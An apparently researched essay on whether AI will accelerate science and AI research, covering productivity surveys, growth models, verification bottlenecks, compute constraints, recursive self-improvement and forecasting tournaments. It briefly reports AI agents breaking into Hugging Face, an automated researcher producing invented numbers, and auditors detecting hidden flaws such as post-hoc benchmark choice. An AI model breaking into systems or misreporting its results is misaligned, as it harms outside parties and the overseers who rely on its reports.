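智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that the respondents estimated they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. They thought that without AI, programming would take them nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. Ninety-eight percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

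According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, about half expected some discoveries to arrive three to six years earlier than they otherwise would. This forecast is much milder than Amodei's. For a discovery ten years away, arriving three to six years early means a 1.4- to 2.5-fold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would bring it forward nine years.

The scientists who gave these answers had applied for a chatbot plan, so they probably like AI more and use it better than their colleagues do. They also had to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. The 528 respondents to the survey in Anthropic's study were also all active users of AI, most of them in the life and health sciences. The researchers did not check the classification of OpenAI's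 messages, because they protected participants' privacy by not reading them.

A third company study, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found a smaller gain. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. If they had worked 40 hours before, they could now do the same work in about 33, a gain of about 1.2-fold. This is consistent with AI making some tasks 1.9 times faster if those tasks fill a little over a third of the week. The scientists said they put most of the saved time into more research.

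Companies that sell the tools ran all three studies, and none of the studies compares similar scientists with and without AI. Anthropic has begun a better test, a randomised experiment that gives some social scientists access to Claude Code, but it has not published the results.

Amodei's argument depends more on ideas than on hours. In the OpenAI study, 68% of participants used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, meaning they sent at least three messages on the subject. 智东西 reports that only about 23% of the messages about ideas asked the model to propose a research question. In most of the others, scientists asked for help with their own question or idea. Liao told Nature that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers or how much they matter.

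### What economists expect

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated that AI would raise total American output by at most 0.90% over ten years. His calculation covers AI that does existing tasks more cheaply. He left out the possibility that AI changes science itself because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years, so his estimate assumes that Amodei is wrong and isn't independent evidence against him.

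Charles Jones of Stanford, who studies how new ideas produce economic growth, took the possibility more seriously. In a 2024 thought experiment, he asked how much danger people should accept from AI if it could raise growth to 10% a year. His later work is more cautious and treats the economy as a chain in which the weakest links limit output. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy and AI did all of it instantly, output would rise by only 50%, by the same bottleneck formula as before, 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

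In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is 4% above its usual path after 20 years of automation and 19% above it after 40. If the economy normally grows 2% a year, it would reach those levels two years early and nearly nine years early, respectively. Growth speeds up in the model, but far too slowly to resemble a compressed century. However, the model covers the whole economy, and a cure for a common cancer could be an enormous advance in medicine yet add little to national output within ten years.

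Agrawal and colleagues look inside science. They treat new knowledge as the product of existing knowledge, the number of scientists and scientific productivity, and divide productivity into four stages:

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

Taken literally, this is far more optimistic than the bottleneck formula. It implies that getting ten times better at posing questions would raise total productivity tenfold, even if the tests stayed the same. Under the bottleneck formula, if the four stages took equal time and only the first became ten times faster, productivity would rise 1.3-fold.

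The two calculations describe different kinds of improvement. Gains at different stages of research multiply when a better question makes every later test more valuable, but they only add when AI just finishes a stage sooner. Amodei's forecast requires gains that multiply, while most of the gains scientists report are time savings. The main question in this dispute is which kind AI mostly brings, and measuring time savings can't settle it.

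Agrawal and colleagues don't expect anything close to a tenfold gain, and would call a doubling of long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational. They assume that human judgement will remain hard to replace for about ten years, particularly where data is sparse. They also discount the optimism of AI company heads, who may believe their own forecasts but need to attract investors. That is a fair reason for caution about Amodei, though his argument could still be sound.

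### Harder ideas and more papers

A tenfold gain also might not last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, treats economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. The number of researchers has risen for decades while growth has not, so research productivity must have fallen. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

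This changes how much effort Amodei's forecast requires. Suppose biology follows the economy-wide rate and the number of biologists would have grown just enough to keep progress steady. By year 50, each advance would take 14 times as much effort as today, and the whole period would take about 250 years of work at today's level. Doing that work in five years would take 50 times today's effort, not ten. If the number of biologists would instead have stayed constant, ten times would be enough, but human biologists would also have discovered less over the 50 years.

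Millions of AI copies could do 50 times as much thinking, and Agrawal and colleagues add that AI is good at searching the huge sets of combinations that make later discoveries hard. But more thinking and better searching would not provide 50 times as many laboratories.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor interpret the same history differently in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025). They argue that production can't be the bottleneck, because science already produces far more papers without progressing faster. They compare AI to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue. Scientists have limited time to read, and careers depend on publishing, so more papers can prevent a new idea from spreading. They also worry that researchers will keep a bad theory for longer if AI gives them accurate predictions without a better one.

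If ideas are getting harder to find, more effort still brings more progress, but each advance takes more work. If the system rewards papers over discoveries, more effort could bring less progress. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the historical record, because both would lead to more papers per advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing where a result matters only if other scientists notice and absorb it. It applies less to a drug, which can help patients whether or not most biologists have read the paper. AI can also help clean up some of the literature. NDTV Profit reports that an AI data editor in Schwartz's project checked the files behind 4,452 economics papers to see whether others could reproduce the results. Such checks help with errors, but they don't change the career rewards for publishing many papers.

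In his own project, Schwartz produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, using a toolkit for exact calculations that Claude helped him build. The connections he found were often correct but unremarkable until specialists pointed him towards questions of interest in their fields (Schwartz, 2026, *Claude-shaped science*). An ecologist warned him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped to turn it into a better model. The calculations took little human time, but finding out which of them mattered still required an expert in each field.

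### Checking as the new limit

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into the same limit because their agent swarms produced results faster than the two of them could review. They had supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and where possible the agents verified it by proof or computation before writing it up. The swarms worked in five areas, including optimisation, thermodynamics and catalysis. They also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody has carried these out yet. Much of the output looked like the incremental advances that make up most of a scientist's results.

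Some of the results came from a model that the public had been able to buy access to for almost two months, so other laboratories could already have the same backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that journals rely on authors to check their own work before a referee does. A person who generates more than they can read can't check all of it.

The scientists in Google's survey describe a milder version, with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need for more help verifying results. Of the 637 respondents, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that about 45% of participants in the OpenAI study said checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. Liao and colleagues found that participants followed up on about a third of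 their requests, more often when a task needed greater expertise.

Checking can be added to the bottleneck formula. If AI does a share p of the work instantly, and checking takes a fraction c of the time saved, then:

total gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + c × p)

| Share of the work AI does | No checking | Checking takes 10% of the saving | Checking takes 25% of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
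| 52% | 2.1× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 90% | 10× | 5.3× | 3.1× |
| 100% | no limit | 10× | 4× |

At today's levels of automation, checking AI's work modestly reduces what scientists gain from it. If AI did nearly everything else, the speed-up would depend on how quickly people could check the results. A tenfold speed-up would require them to check a result in a tenth of the time they would have needed to produce it.

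Software can do some of the checking. Lean checks mathematical proofs once people have agreed on the formal statement. In Enveda's test, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had identified in 1,061 pages of documents, and seven more. More than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. But a reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model that did the work. A second copy of that model can then catch slips but not mistaken assumptions. In most sciences, there is also no program that can tell whether an experiment measured what its designer intended.

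Gusev and Bernal Neira warn against treating any such limit as permanent, because newer models have repeatedly overcome weaknesses measured in older ones. They also cite a less optimistic theoretical analysis, which concludes that human effort stays proportional to how much of the work is truly new, however capable the agents become. If a tenth of a project is truly new and people need as long as ever to understand that part, the project can go at most ten times faster. Routine projects could go much faster, but the most original ones, including the rare discoveries Amodei's forecast depends on, would speed up least.

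## The forecast of an automated AI researcher by 2028

AI research differs from most sciences because its experiments run on computers and its results can improve the AI systems that do the research. If an AI system finds a better training method, its developer can use that method to build a better AI researcher without waiting for faster chips. With this feedback, AI could improve faster than computing hardware, but the feedback could also stall if testing new ideas takes more computing power than companies have.

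### OpenAI's two deadlines

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI gave the same dates.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the earlier goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI judged its own success and did not publish a pass mark, such as a minimum success rate on tasks of a given length.

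OpenAI did publish some evidence. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows for human direction and real interns need help too. But the definition also includes tasks that take several days, which this figure doesn't cover.

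The goal for 2028 is harder to grade. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). But supervision could mean a conversation every hour or a review every month. Either way, the goal is less demanding than recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement.

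The time horizon offers a rough check on the date. METR estimated it at 16 hours or more in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16. AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) similarly cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These dates are consistent with OpenAI's goal, but a system that fails half the time would still need someone to identify its failures.

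OpenAI could also miss the date by choice. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and says it will slow or stop development again if it can't make a system safe enough.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues say the rise began in March, and describe the work Claude led as research that AI completed with only high-level human supervision.

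This is a large change in about six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rating based only on the record of a task may miss human contributions, such as an approach that a manager suggested in a meeting. The scale also has sharp boundaries. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level called "AI collaborates", in which AI does large pieces under close human direction, so a modest increase in autonomy could move a lot of it across the next boundary.

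Even if the rating is right, having AI lead a quarter of the work might not speed up research much. Under the bottleneck formula, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if AI did 26% of the work instantly.

Progress is even harder to estimate from the amount of AI activity. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday in mid-August, and 5.7 by November. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities.

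Estimates of how much faster staff work with AI vary widely:

- Anthropic staff reported a roughly 4-fold gain in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred a gain of more than 2-fold. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that each line was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with him.
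- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55-fold overall and 1.75-fold for research engineering.

The survey figure is the least reliable of these, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

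A better measure would be how quickly the models improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that internal AI systems were probably contributing. Anthropic's computing power and staff also grew, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. Anthropic said that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it had not yet done so.

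Companies have a strong reason to automate the remaining steps. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing that wait would make a session five times faster, although the person may be using the time to decide what to do next. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### The AI Scientist and its critics

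*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system built to carry out a whole research project. A person gives it a topic in machine learning. The system proposes ideas, discards those that resemble existing papers, writes code and runs experiments, then develops the most promising results. It then writes a paper, which an automated reviewer scores.

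In 2025, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

This was the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed such a review, but the test was easy. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. With three typical workshop papers, the chance that at least one is accepted is 97% (1 − 0.3³). The researchers also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit them. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

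Yamada and colleagues also found that newer language models produced better papers, according to their automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as human reviewers' in an earlier test, but it accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. A reviewer this lenient can still detect a trend, but it is a poor judge of whether a particular paper is sound.

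An outside audit of The AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues found more serious problems, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, but four of these contained wrong or invented numbers, so only three of the twelve ideas produced a paper without such numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new.

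Beel and colleagues published their audit in 2025, so the best current systems probably make fewer mistakes. A finding by Luo and colleagues should remain useful as models improve. They tested how well an auditor could detect hidden flaws in automated research, such as choosing a favourable benchmark after seeing the results. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with the records of how the system had done the work. A polished paper is therefore weak evidence that an automated researcher did good research, and anyone grading OpenAI's 2028 goal would need the system's logs.

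*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies The AI Scientist as a system that does the research while people verify it. The survey finds current systems strong at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating results and abandoning bad directions. A human intern has similar weaknesses but can't produce thousands of papers for a supervisor to check.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

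Suppose these weaknesses disappear and a company can run a million good AI researchers. They would still need computing power for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this with a production function, the kind of formula that Hanson had found missing from Moravec's model in 1998:

output = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

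K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight γ is the importance of experiments, and σ measures how easily labour and experiments can replace each other. They are complements, like drivers and lorries, when σ is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1.

If γ and σ are both 0.5, the formula becomes:

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

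With K and L both at 1, output is 1. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the term 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches only 2. If σ is 2 instead, the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², and output has no upper limit. The table shows output for different amounts of labour, with K fixed at 1 and equal weights.

| Research labour (L) | Complements (σ = 0.5) | In between (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
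|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If labour and experiments are strong complements, AI progress will keep following hardware even after AI has replaced every human researcher. If they substitute easily, progress no longer has to follow hardware, because a large automated workforce can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Even if they are complements, more labour can still raise output substantially. With a weight of 0.1 on experiments, unlimited labour would raise output tenfold before the shortage of chips prevented further growth.

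Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing easily substitutes for researchers, companies should buy far more of it per employee as its relative price falls. A tenfold fall should raise computing per employee about 3-fold if σ is 0.5 and 100-fold if σ is 2.

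This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and computing are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then divided research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Larger models may need larger experiments, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. The second method gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

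The data can't settle which of the two versions is right, and that choice matters more than the precision of either estimate. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias the estimates only if the true ratio varied, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

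There are reasonable arguments for each version. Kaplan's mistaken advice on model size made little difference in small experiments but a large difference at scale, which suggests that some ideas need big tests. But scaling laws exist because researchers can often extrapolate from small models, and better researchers might extrapolate further. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. From the limited data available, they conclude that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less.

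OpenAI seems to have too few chips for all the experiments its researchers want to run. In August, it restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other work took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This doesn't show how much faster progress would be with more chips. The agents also use chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

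A shortage of training compute could be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to use it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms aren't this rigid, but if much past progress came from methods that help only at large scale, past rates of algorithmic progress would overstate what an automated researcher could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

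### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping a programmer to fully automatic research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

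return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. Feedback therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 / 6.5).

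To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They took the 4-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff as an upper estimate of the change in productivity, since early evidence did not clearly show any gain from AI. A 4-fold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

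The conclusion depends on when the gains arrived. This table repeats the calculation with the lower estimates and shows the result if the whole gain came with the last 8 points.

| Total gain in productivity | Gain per point over 16 points | Gain per point over the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 19% |
| 2× (Kwa's minimum) | 4% | 9% |
| 1.55× (Redwood Research) | 3% | 6% |

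Only the staff's own estimate passes the 15% threshold, and only if the gain is recent. These figures also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. However, the threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research, *r*, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, and at 1.9 the threshold falls to about 8%. The most likely answer is therefore "not yet", but the evidence can't show how much stronger the feedback would have to become. In a note on an earlier version of the work, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

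Chan and colleagues are more concerned with what happens after full automation, when the number of automated researchers a company can run grows in proportion to the efficiency of its algorithms. If *r* is above 1, this growth more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to do this. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed within the estimated range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

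A simplified calculation shows how much this date depends on *r*. Suppose algorithms improve 3-fold a year when automation is complete, and additional AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. Progress then becomes ten times faster after 1.7 years if *r* is 1.9, but after 4.9 years if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is exactly 1, the feedback never speeds up progress. These figures assume that labour can substitute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, another recent model of this feedback, leaves open whether limits on training or experimental compute could prevent such an explosion.

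Chan's paper has 22 authors, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Like the Anthropic staff polled about Nobel-level discoveries, the company authors have inside knowledge and a commercial interest. The paper still agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, but adds that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it.

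Better data could narrow the disagreement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current evaluations measure parts of the feedback but not how a more capable AI researcher affects the productivity of later AI development. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power to test directly whether one can replace the other, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

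Self-sustaining acceleration might also be limited to AI research and similar work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program run faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could improve very quickly because an automated researcher can test thousands of changes to a program and keep whatever scores best. The same system might make little difference in biology or medicine, where feedback is slower and less certain. OpenAI could then meet its 2028 goal, and AI progress could outpace hardware progress in coding and mathematics, while most laboratory sciences advanced little faster than before.

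## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from individuals or from companies with a product to sell. Surveys and tournaments collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people, so researchers can see how much the forecasters disagree, how their predicted dates change over time and, once a question resolves, who was right.

### How AI Impacts asks for a date

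AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the last round in September 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2022 and 2023 rounds worked. Participants answered each question about timing with three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half were given the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities.

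The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one participant gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and the published date would be 2040, although the first expects the event much earlier and the second much later.

The two questions about human-level AI are when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when that will be true of every occupation. Both are about what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. The table gives the dates by which each has a forecast 50% chance of happening. The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

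| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Survey respondents' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years, and about three quarters of the drop came after 2022. Anyone who expects the next survey to move the date earlier again has reason to think the current estimate of 2042 is too late.

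The dates for occupations make little sense beside the dates for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people could also do every job. Yet respondents have put the automation of all jobs 56 to 104 years after machines can do every task better. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that participants answered the occupation question after several others, including one where they had to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over.

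The forecasts also depend on how the survey asks for probabilities. In 2023, people asked to name the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. These differences are larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. But the questions stayed nearly the same from round to round, so changes in the dates are more informative than the dates themselves.

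Forecasts can also shift because samples are small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that asked some of the 2016 participants again. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few people replied that the change could be due to chance.

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses to take its latest survey and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers think the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. The responses also predate all the mathematical results of 2026.

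### What researchers expected for science

The surveys also cover particular tasks. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The exceptions included proving publishable mathematical theorems, solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and writing a machine-learning paper.

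By the autumn of 2026, an AI system had produced an apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and other systems had proved new theorems that experts accepted. The forecasts for mathematics therefore look much too late, though someone who requires the AI to work without any human help could disagree. It is less clear whether the forecasts for machine-learning papers were too late, because the AI-written paper that passed review in 2025 was submitted to a workshop with a high acceptance rate.

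Respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and shop assistants long before AI researchers. But of the four occupations in the survey, AI researcher was the only one for which respondents in 2023 gave an earlier date than respondents in 2016.

The answers on shorter-term tasks also moved less than the headline date. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks in the survey since 2016, 15 had later dates than in that first round, even though the headline date had moved earlier.

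Participants also judged whether AI that does nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, which bears on Amodei's compressed century. The median answer was "even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. However, the median participant gave only a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years after machines can do every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

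### Do experts know more than amateurs?

Before the large surveys, researchers had only scattered predictions to study. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and amateurs predicted similar dates, and many in both groups chose a date 15 to 25 years away.

If experts had useful private knowledge, their dates would probably differ from everyone else's. The similarity is a reason for some caution about the latest AI Impacts survey, whose 18-year wait falls within the same popular range. It isn't conclusive, because amateurs may simply repeat what they hear from experts.

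But experts have not always expected human-level AI within a generation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that Donald Michie held at a London lecture series in 1972, in which most respondents thought it would take 50 years or more. Those who said "more than 50" were right. A survey from 2012–13 gave a median of 2040, only two years from AI Impacts' latest date, although researchers' estimates had moved to 2061 in between.

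### The Brier score and the 2022 tournament

Forecasts about distant dates can't be scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, has therefore asked many questions that resolve within a few years. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people who had forecast unusually well in earlier tournaments. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

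A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is:

score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did in July 2025, so they scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. If it hadn't, they would have scored 0.0005. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

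The score rewards honesty. If an event really has probability p, the average score of someone who says f is:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only if the forecast equals p. The second comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. Since the second term depends on the questions, comparing two people's scores is fair only if they answered the same ones.

The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. It also gives a score for each probability, treating it as a yes-or-no forecast of that outcome.

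| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (57-subject exam) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

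Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but experts were less accurate on the climate questions. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, which was further from the actual cost of $7.50 than the superforecasters' estimate.

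Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology, so their better results on AI may reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. This mildly supports the extrapolations of Moravec and his successors, at least over a few years, but offers less support over decades because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules naturally predict well.

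### LEAP and the Millennium Prize question

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. LEAP's second survey was about science. According to *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered it between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

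The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. If the result holds, what the experts were asked to forecast happened 14 years before the deadline.

This case shows a weakness of the Brier score. The same belief can score well or terribly depending on the question's deadline. A forecast of 60% for an event that happens scores 0.16, which is good. But if the chance was the same in every year, 60% by 2040 meant only about 6% in the first year. The same forecaster would have scored 0.88 on a question about that year alone.

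In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

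These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining that with the median arrival date of 2050 gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%). The chance reaches 50% several years later.

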